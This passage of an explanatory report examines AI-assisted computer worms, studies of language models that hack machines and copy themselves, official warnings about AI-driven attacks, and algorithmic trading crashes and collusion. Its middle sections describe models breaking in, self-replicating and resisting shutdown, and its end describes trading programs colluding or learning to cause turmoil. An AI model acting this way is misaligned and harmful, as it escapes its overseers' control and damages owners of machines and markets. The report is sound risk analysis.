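If p is willingness times capability for one class, then 1 − p is the probability that this class does not attack. Multiplying those values across the five classes gives the probability that nobody attacks, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of at least one attack. Multiplying that probability by the damage gives the expected damage from the first major worm of the year. The estimate excludes later worms because a first attack might lead to better security or to imitators.

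Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to being capable of a worm attack is making an "elite exploit", which is code that takes control of very widely used software without any action by the user. Their best evidence is from 2017. The US National Security Agency had made such exploits, an anonymous group published them in April, and both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them by the end of June. Brokers on the grey market pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit.

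The same episode also counts somewhat against them. The exploits were freely available, yet no hobbyist or lone professional used them to build a major worm. Building the rest of a worm may therefore also be a serious obstacle, although most potential victims had installed the fix within about three months, so beginners had little time.

The table shows the median estimates for a world without further progress in AI. Each cell gives the authors' figure, then that of the cybersecurity experts they surveyed, then that of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

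| Class of attacker | Willing to release a worm | Able to make an elite exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| State team of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

The attackers most likely to want to release a major worm almost certainly can't build one, which is why AI help could matter so much. Halstead and Righetti, the superforecasters and the experts disagree most about teams of ten, such as criminal gangs. Multiplying the median estimates, including those for the remaining work, gives a yearly probability of a major worm of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. These results are rough because they use only the medians, whereas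 Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over the full range of each estimate. An estimate based on past worms is about 13% a year, but it uses only two worms, both from the same year.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, including 8 experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including 4 experts. The expert medians in the table come from those four people. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

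Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers make elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They were also to assume that the AI was open-weight and had no safeguards. The first-wave medians for 2026 were:

| Question about 2026 | Experts, without the AI advance | Experts, with it | Superforecasters, without it | Superforecasters, with it |
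|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The dollar figures are hard to believe. Data-damaging worms cost an average of around $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025, and Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' starting values of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their 12% estimate implies an expected loss of about $2.4 billion from the first big worm, and smaller worms could hardly account for the rest of the $15 billion. The three- to fivefold increase is more credible than the totals, since exaggerating both values by the same factor doesn't change the ratio.

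The risk model puts the added damage lower, at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Within each group, the 90% range for expected damage spans a factor of ten to a hundred. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders from the same AI, so the figure is probably too high, at least in the long run. Software companies could use such AI to find and repair flaws before they release a product. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage for the first few weeks or months after a new model comes out, but consider the longer-term effect unclear.

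The risk depends heavily on whether AI that can make elite exploits also helps with the remaining work. By Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, a lone professional has an 8% chance of completing that work. If AI only raised the chance of making the exploit to 25%, the yearly probability of a worm from this class of attacker would be about 1.7%. If it also raised the 8% to 50%, the probability would be about 11%, more than twice their figure for all attackers today. They think AI would probably help with both tasks, because both depend on programming skill.

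The model may also understate the risk from lone hackers, because it treats everyone in a class as equally able. Respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. If a quarter of them could make elite exploits, that would be thousands of people, and only one would have to succeed. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the number of attackers should perhaps have been a separate part of the model.

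Respondents also assessed two alternatives to open release, keeping the AI behind a company's safeguards and giving selected defenders a four-month head start. The median respondent in each group expected either policy to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough.

### Forecasts that already look late

Respondents did not expect AI to reach the imagined level soon. Halstead and Righetti give the experts' median date as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the superforecasters' as 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced them 181 times for the same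 flaws.

When Halstead and Righetti wrote, they did not think AI had reached the level in their scenario, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. None of the exploits they reviewed met every part of their definition of "elite", and expert teams with large computing budgets had produced them, not lone hackers. But Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would be enough for their scenario.

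Mythos also shortens the time defenders have to install a security update before attackers can exploit the flaws it fixes. In one test it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the update's release. Halstead and Righetti estimate that users of popular software take two weeks to three months to install 90% of updates.

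## Worms and attacks run by small AI models

Halstead and Righetti's estimates cover worms that people write with AI's help. A worm could also choose how to attack each new computer by using an AI model that it carries or that runs on a machine it has infected. Since 2025, five research groups have tested parts of this idea, most of them with models that anyone can download. Some of their programs spread from machine to machine, but only in networks the researchers had built for the tests.

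### What a language model changes

A traditional worm uses flaws that its creator chose in advance. WannaCry, for example, could not break into a computer that had the right security update. A worm that contains a language model can look for whichever flaws a particular machine has, because the model has learned about many of them. No single update would stop such a worm, so owners would have to fix most of the known flaws on their machines. Many organisations struggle to install even one update on time.

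Unusual software also gives less protection against a worm that uses a language model. A fixed worm can't enter a machine that runs only programs its author never considered, but a language model may have enough information about those programs to find a way in. However, if all copies of the worm run the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a defence that reliably confuses the model might stop every copy at once.

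The worm runs an open-weight model on its victims' own machines, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account. In this respect it is no harder to stop than NotPetya, which had no provider either. But the safeguards that AI companies build into their services offer no protection against it.

The worm's main handicap is its size. Slammer was 376 bytes, while even a small language model takes up billions of bytes and needs a lot of memory and computing power. The model also has to produce a long series of answers for each machine it attacks. All this creates traffic and takes time, which gives defenders more evidence of the attack and more time to notice it.

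### From copying to breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help. Some of the 11 used models small enough to run on a personal computer, with only 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). More capable systems were generally better at copying themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had assessed their own models on related tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal, but the Fudan researchers dispute this.

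The figure of 11 counts systems, not attempts, so it doesn't show how reliably any of them succeeded. Copying is also only part of what an AI would need to do to spread on its own. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of tests that covers four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (its parameters), copying them onto other computers, and staying there for a long time. The five frontier models they tested succeeded at many of the individual tasks and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. This is compatible with the Fudan result, because a system that can copy itself may still have no way to get onto somebody else's machine.

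Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested both abilities together in May 2026 by telling models to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up a working copy of an AI system there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The table shows how often the models succeeded. Its last column is 1 divided by the success rate.

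| Model | Type | Successful attempts | Average attempts per new copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Frontier, earlier generation | 0% | None succeeded |
| Opus 4 | Frontier, earlier generation | 6% | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight, 122 billion parameters | 6% to 19% | 5 to 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight, 27 billion parameters | 33% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Frontier at the time | 33% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Frontier at the time | 81% | 1.2 |

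The smaller Qwen model, which ran on a single data-centre chip, outperformed a model more than four times its size and matched GPT-5.4, so parameter count is a poor guide to this kind of danger. Opus 4.6's result is less alarming than it looks, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's weights, not their own. A copy made by Opus 4.6 would run on Qwen and attack the next machine with Qwen's lower success rate.

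Air and colleagues point out that a successful copy can repeat the process against a new target. Whether this leads to a large outbreak depends on m, the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. With a success rate of 33%, each copy needs more than three attempts for m to exceed 1. The attempts have to be on different machines, because a model that failed to get into a machine once is likely to fail there again, and so are its copies.

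### Objections to the Palisade experiment

Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* raised several objections, the most important being that the researchers had planted the weaknesses in the test machines. A success rate measured on those machines is weak evidence of how the model would do on ordinary ones, many of which have no weakness it could use.

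As a rough calculation, suppose only one machine in 20 has a usable weakness, and the model gets into a third of those. The average number of attempts per new copy rises from 3 to about 60. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy needs two and a half days to produce another. A company that finds and removes infected machines within a day would keep m below 1, and the outbreak would die out, but the same worm would keep spreading on machines that nobody checks for months. Because the weaknesses were planted, the measured rates are a bad guide to how fast the worm would spread, but that doesn't rule out its spreading.

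Another objection is that the models reproduced because the researchers told them to, not because they decided to. This matters a great deal for the fear that an AI might choose to escape, but much less for worms, because anyone who releases a worm wants it to spread and will tell it to. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, meant to calm readers when he called the system "a worm with a planner attached", but the phrase also describes the danger fairly.

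The experts also expected the copying to attract attention. The file that the Palisade system copied was about 119 gigabytes, over 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it at 100 megabits a second, a fairly ordinary speed, would take more than two and a half hours. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources.

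This argument is good for frontier models but weaker for small ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, sending such a model over the same connection would take more than four and a half days, while sending a model with 27 billion parameters would take 36 minutes. Many companies would still notice an unexplained 27-gigabyte transfer to one of their machines, but a household might not.

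Palisade's researchers reply that the trend matters more than the present limits. Within about a year, the best success rate among Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81%. In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes the group's director, Jeffrey Ladish, who goes much further. He thinks people will soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI, because it could steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment doesn't support that claim about frontier models, since the ones tested copied a model that was already free to download. It does support a narrower worry about open-weight models, whose weights can be copied without theft.

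Watkins considers AI worms less urgent for now than ordinary ransomware and stolen passwords, and expects criminals to use AI mainly to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out. Live Science also describes a September 2025 preprint that argues that the ability to copy itself does not make an AI dangerous, and that its goals, its persistence and its access to tools and networks matter far more. The person who releases a worm supplies its goal, so the main obstacles left are persistence and access.

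### A worm in a mixed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) described a worm to which some of these objections don't apply. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, asked whether small, free models are too weak and unreliable to threaten whole networks, as much of the public debate had assumed. Their prototype worm used one open-weight model that runs on a single graphics chip. They released the worm in an isolated virtual network of servers, office computers and smaller connected devices, all with weaknesses common in company networks.

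The worm reached half the network in about five days. It was much slower than earlier worms because it needed hundreds of answers from the model for each machine it attacked. It ran on the computing power of the machines it had infected, so each new victim cost the attacker no money. The worm could also use stronger machines to control those too weak to run a model.

In Halstead and Righetti's risk model, the main obstacle to a major worm is an elite exploit worth millions of dollars. Guan and colleagues' worm did not need one because it relied on publicly known weaknesses that owners had not fixed. It could also use a newly published flaw within hours, long before most users install the fix. Such a worm may therefore avoid the most expensive part of the work, but it spreads far more slowly than WannaCry or NotPetya did.

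The test network was unusually easy to cross because nothing separated one part from another. Guan and colleagues call it a worst case and say that even basic divisions would have substantially limited the worm. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left consistent traces that a company's monitoring systems could look for. A real attacker could try to avoid leaving these traces, but hiding would probably limit the worm's spread, since a worm that sends less traffic has fewer chances to reach other machines.

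Guan and colleagues believe that cheap attacks of this kind will make every machine on the internet a potential target, if only as a base for attacking others. They may be right about the cost of computing, but attackers have also held back for other reasons. Conficker's makers did so because their worm had become too conspicuous, and an AI worm would have the same problem, at least for anyone hoping to make money from it.

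Other researchers can't easily check the result. Guan and colleagues took advice from Canadian authorities and left out the model's name and other details that could help an attacker. They don't plan to publish the code, though the University of Toronto is setting up a process to give approved researchers access for defensive work. They argue that they were right to publish the finding because criminals and states are probably working on similar worms and defenders need time to prepare.

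### Household devices

Companies can monitor their own networks, but hardly anyone monitors devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices. They also concluded that a network of these copies would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

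Researchers tested three parts of running and spreading an AI worm. A 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. In the last test, an AI worm had to spread through eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed all the steps. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

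Slow text generation severely limited the real devices. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that rate, a 500-token paragraph would take over 20 minutes, and attacking one machine would take nearly two days if it required 300 answers of 200 tokens each. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days.

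A slowly spreading worm is dangerous only if people respond even more slowly. Suppose the number of infected devices doubles every three days. If owners disconnect infected devices within three days, the number doubles once. If nobody does anything for 60 days, it doubles 20 times, and one infected device becomes about a million, provided that many vulnerable devices are within reach. Few people check a television box for infections, so 60 days is plausible in homes. But a television box controls very little, so a million of them could do serious harm mainly by attacking more important machines.

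Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux software project, rejected the whole conclusion. As Nolan reports, Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, adding that even so it had not supported the headline. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was milder, calling the research a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

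Kurtzer is right about the demonstration. The imitation devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so the model ran on a separate server, and defenders could have stopped the worm by switching that server off. Zhou and Freeman had stated this limit themselves, and had described their result as an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing passwords. Their warning depends on a forecast that small models will soon do what GLM-5.2 did, and Kurtzer's objections to the test don't settle whether that forecast is right.

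If small models keep improving at their past rate, as the forecast assumes, one would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate, and the forecast period had not yet ended in early December. Palisade's results suggest that the gap was already fairly narrow in May, when a model with 27 billion parameters completed a different chain in a third of its attempts. But that model ran on a data-centre chip, and a small model that matched GLM-5.2 in a simulation would still have to run fast enough on a television box. Zhou and Freeman expect small self-copying systems to become possible soon after the gap closes.

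### Attacks outside the laboratory

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise mainly to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security professionals wrote much of this software to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used one such program to breach the European Commission in October.

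People still choose the targets and supervise these attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), so the attacks are not worms. The AI makes them faster, cheaper and more thorough. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the software gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Attackers can now find an exposed system in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

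Like the attacks the NCSC described, Guan and colleagues' worm used known weaknesses that the owners could have fixed, and it was easy to detect. The NCSC warned that later software may be harder to detect. The rise in reported attacks is harder to interpret because organisations notice conspicuous attacks more often. Some of the increase may reflect how easy the new attacks are to detect, and the reports would omit any attacks that went unnoticed.

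The agency's head, Richard Horne, had already warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His reason was that AI can find long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, not that it has invented new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number that attackers used. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough.

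On 5 December the FBI followed with its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments, police forces and other critical infrastructure. In the title, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not superhuman systems. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an order from the Trump administration requires the agency to replace the older term with the new one.

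The FBI did not name any victims or attackers, or say how many incidents there had been. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but it did not give a number either. Without figures for incidents, losses or people affected, nobody can tell how much harm these campaigns did or how much of it would have happened without AI.

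A program is hard to withdraw once people have copied it. ThreatRoundup describes an attack program that appeared in July 2026 and was being misused by attackers within weeks. It disappeared from its main download site on 8 October. A search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 control pages for the program, 90% of which first appeared in the records after 8 October. Security researchers run some of these pages, and publicity about the attacks may have attracted new users. Even so, removing the original did not stop copies from spreading, and an open-weight model would be just as hard to recall.

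## Trading algorithms and sudden market crashes

Most of the trading programs behind the crash of 6 May 2010 belonged to firms that intended no harm, and the programs worked as designed. They caused the damage by reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene.

Share prices can recover by themselves, unlike the files that NotPetya encrypted, which stayed unreadable. In the 2010 crash, prices recovered within minutes and there was little lasting damage. A larger or longer crash could do much more damage if it forced investors to sell or stopped firms from paying each other.

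### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which they released that September. Share prices had been falling since the morning, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company wanted to protect itself against losses on shares it owned, since it would gain on the contracts if share prices fell.

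The company left the sale to a program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell about as many contracts, using both human traders and programs that took price and time into account.

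At first, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts. Their programs trade within fractions of a second and are designed to hold positions only briefly. After building up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, the traders began to sell, and the price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

The fast traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Despite this heavy trading, the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. One lesson the regulators drew, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that heavy trading does not reliably show that a market can absorb a large sale.

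The fall spread to shares because some traders profit from gaps between the price of the E-mini and the prices of the shares in the index. They bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, or funds that hold shares, which pushed those prices down too.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price soon began to rise.

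Some individual shares fell much further. Many firms' programs stopped trading after a large price move so that staff could check for a fault. Each firm had good reason to do this, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids of a cent, which dealers had posted to satisfy a rule that they always offer a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company worth tens of billions of dollars, briefly traded at one cent. The regulators linked these "absurd" prices to the traders' withdrawal, according to *Flash in the pan?*, Finextra's outline of their findings. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

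FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* recounts that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering. The drop was about 9% from the previous day's close, and the index ended the day down about 3%.

When firms paused separately, they took buyers out of a market in which others could still sell, but the exchange's halt stopped all trading at once, so nobody could sell while the buyers were away.

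### How volume fed the selling

Suppose the market trades 50,000 contracts a minute. A program that follows the 9% rule sells 4,500 in the next minute. If fast traders pass contracts among themselves until volume triples to 150,000, the program sells 13,500, even though the number of people who want to own the contracts has not changed.

Whether this feedback dies out depends on how much trading each sale sets off. If each contract the program sells leads to k trades in the following minute, the program responds by selling another 0.09k contracts. When k is 5, each round of extra selling is 45% as large as the last, and the effect soon fades. When k is 15, each round is 35% larger than the last. The rounds start to grow when k exceeds about 11. A minimum price or a fixed limit on the number of contracts sold per minute would have stopped such a loop.

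The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the price hit bottom (roughly 2,700 a minute) and about 40,000 in the six minutes or so afterwards (roughly 6,700 a minute). The faster selling did not stop the recovery once buyers had come back, so the earlier shortage of buyers must have mattered at least as much as the program's speed.

### Disagreement over the cause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected to the regulators' account the day after it appeared, pointing out that the company had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The company made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest part of the fall, which lasted about three and a half minutes.

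The program's delay can explain why this figure is below the 9% target. In the example above, when volume first jumps to 150,000, the program is still selling 4,500 contracts, which is only 3% of the total. It catches up a minute later. The exchange was right that the program was a small part of the market during the worst minutes. But the program had already been selling for nine minutes, and the fast traders had bought some of those contracts and were now trying to sell them.

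In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts did not start the crash, and they traded much as they had on the three days before. They usually sold quickly when prices began to drop, which does little harm on a calm day but made this fall worse because they were competing with the large seller for the few remaining buyers.

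In 2015 US prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, had also contributed to the crash. He had used a program for "spoofing", placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply or demand. On the day of the crash his false sell orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

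Sarao probably made a fragile market slightly worse. He switched the program off at about 2:40, five minutes before the low point, and had spoofed on many other days without causing a crash. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) also finds it unlikely that he caused this one, and attributes it mainly to the state of the market combined with the way the company sold its contracts.

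No single cause seems to have been enough to produce the crash. The same company had made an equally large sale earlier in the year without trouble, and the fast traders were behaving normally. The crash comes close to what Perrow called a normal accident, in which ordinary events combine in a way nobody foresaw.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share dealers in the United States, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a botched software update. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had to install new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

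The old function broke a customer's order into many small ones. It was supposed to stop when the small orders added up to the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked the total. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, which kept sending small orders after those orders had been filled. Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

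Staff misread the problem and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those malfunction too. Before trading opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so a working limit could have kept the loss to a few million dollars. The loss grew roughly in proportion to time because the faulty servers repeated the same mistake without triggering similar mistakes in other firms' systems. The loss also fell mostly on Knight. Prices of several dozen stocks moved sharply, but other traders gained what Knight lost. Investors rescued the company with $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the next year. The harm was local on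 the scale used earlier, though it was enough to ruin the firm.

### Crashes too short for people to see

Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much shorter events in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for cases in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

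The shortest events followed a different statistical pattern from those that lasted around a second or more. Johnson and colleagues concluded that on these shorter timescales people no longer take part, and crowds of programs interact only with each other. They also noticed that the events became more frequent before the 2008 financial crisis, especially in bank shares, and suggested that the two might be linked.

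The count of these events is more convincing than the explanation that crowds of trading programs cause them. A single large order can use up the best offers on several exchanges in a fraction of a second, which would produce ten price moves in a row even if no crowd of programs was involved. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, traced many similar events to a type of order that does this, and to US rules that encouraged it. The link to the 2008 financial crisis is weaker still. Bank shares were volatile before the crisis for obvious reasons, and volatile shares have more sudden moves of every kind.

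Fast traders may soften many sudden price moves. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, found that fast traders usually bought when a single share plunged and sold when it soared. But when several shares moved sharply at once, they tended to add to the pressure on prices. This pattern is worrying because fast traders may stop steadying prices when trouble is widespread.

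### Circuit breakers and limits on orders

In 2010 the United States already had a circuit breaker for the whole share market, but it required a 10% drop in the Dow, so the fall of about 9% did not trigger it. Regulators then lowered the thresholds and added rules for individual shares and for brokers.

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker, revised in 2013 | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 pm |
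| Market-wide circuit breaker, last stage | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Price bands for single shares, from 2013 | For most large companies, the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% above and below its recent average | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
| Market access rule, adopted in 2010 | An order would exceed limits that the broker has set in advance | The broker's system blocks the order |

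The SEC also banned placeholder bids like the one-cent bids of 2010. The market access rule was already in force when Knight's servers failed, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished under it. The rule required firms to have working controls but could not ensure that they had connected them properly.

The market-wide circuit breaker had its main test in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus pandemic triggered the 7% halt on four days. The decline did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. The halts probably gave investors time to think, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

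The rules for single shares performed worse on 24 August 2015. They caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, most of them in the first hour or so of trading. Many of the 471 were funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other, but they can't do this safely when some of the shares have stopped trading. As a result, the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their shares, so the halts helped cause the kind of mispricing they were meant to prevent. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

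China had a worse experience with a rule, introduced on 4 January 2016, that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors who feared being unable to sell later had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended.

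Limits on orders have a mixed record too. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but a sensible upper limit on order size would have blocked it all. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order, and some share indexes plunged for a few minutes.

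Trading halts also cover only some markets. The currency market has no central exchange that can halt all trading, and in October 2016 the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes. A Bank for International Settlements report found that a pause in currency futures trading in Chicago may have made the crash worse, because many firms' programs relied on the futures price and withdrew from the market when it disappeared.

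In *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a private investor asked what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to disrupt the markets. Trading halts are one safeguard. An attacker would also have to sell at falling prices to investors who could profit from the recovery, so each attempt would be expensive, and a brief crash would achieve little. The danger would be greater if markets were already under strain.

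### Trading programs that learn

The program that sold the 75,000 contracts followed a rule that a person could read and correct. A program that learns from data may act on patterns that its owner never wrote down and can't easily inspect. Regulators worry that many such programs could act alike, and that some might learn to profit from market turmoil.

Programs could act alike because they share a model, training data or a goal. The multiple-choice tests described earlier suggest that models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trading models can cause trouble together even when they are right. If a hundred funds correctly conclude that a bond has become riskier and all sell it within a second, there may be nobody left to buy.

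A less familiar danger is that a trading program could learn to cause the market turmoil it profits from. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward, which for a trading program is profit. If it makes most of its money on days of sharp price swings, and its orders are large enough to cause some of those swings, it could learn to place such orders more often, even without any concept of a crisis. The Bank of England described this possibility in an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system.

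Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had raised similar concerns a year earlier. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* summarises his warning that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that escape detection or make outside shocks worse. Hall said that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In remarks reported in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether AI might bring more sophisticated manipulation and more crowded trades, in which too many investors hold the same position.

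These mechanisms are plausible, but no real crash is known to have come from a program that learned to cause one. A single program would have to trade in very large volumes to move a major market, and moving prices on purpose is illegal. There is better evidence for collusion between programs, which researchers have seen emerge in simulations.

### Simulated markets

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji ran the best-known simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In each round, a few speculators receive information about an asset's value and decide how much to trade. Other investors trade partly at random, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. If the speculators trade heavily, their orders reveal what they know, the price moves close to the true value and little profit remains. Each speculator earns more if they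 all hold back.

The speculators are simple reinforcement-learning programs. Each keeps a table with an estimate of how much every available action earns in the long run, and updates it after each round. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Dou and colleagues measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. The programs regularly scored well above 0.

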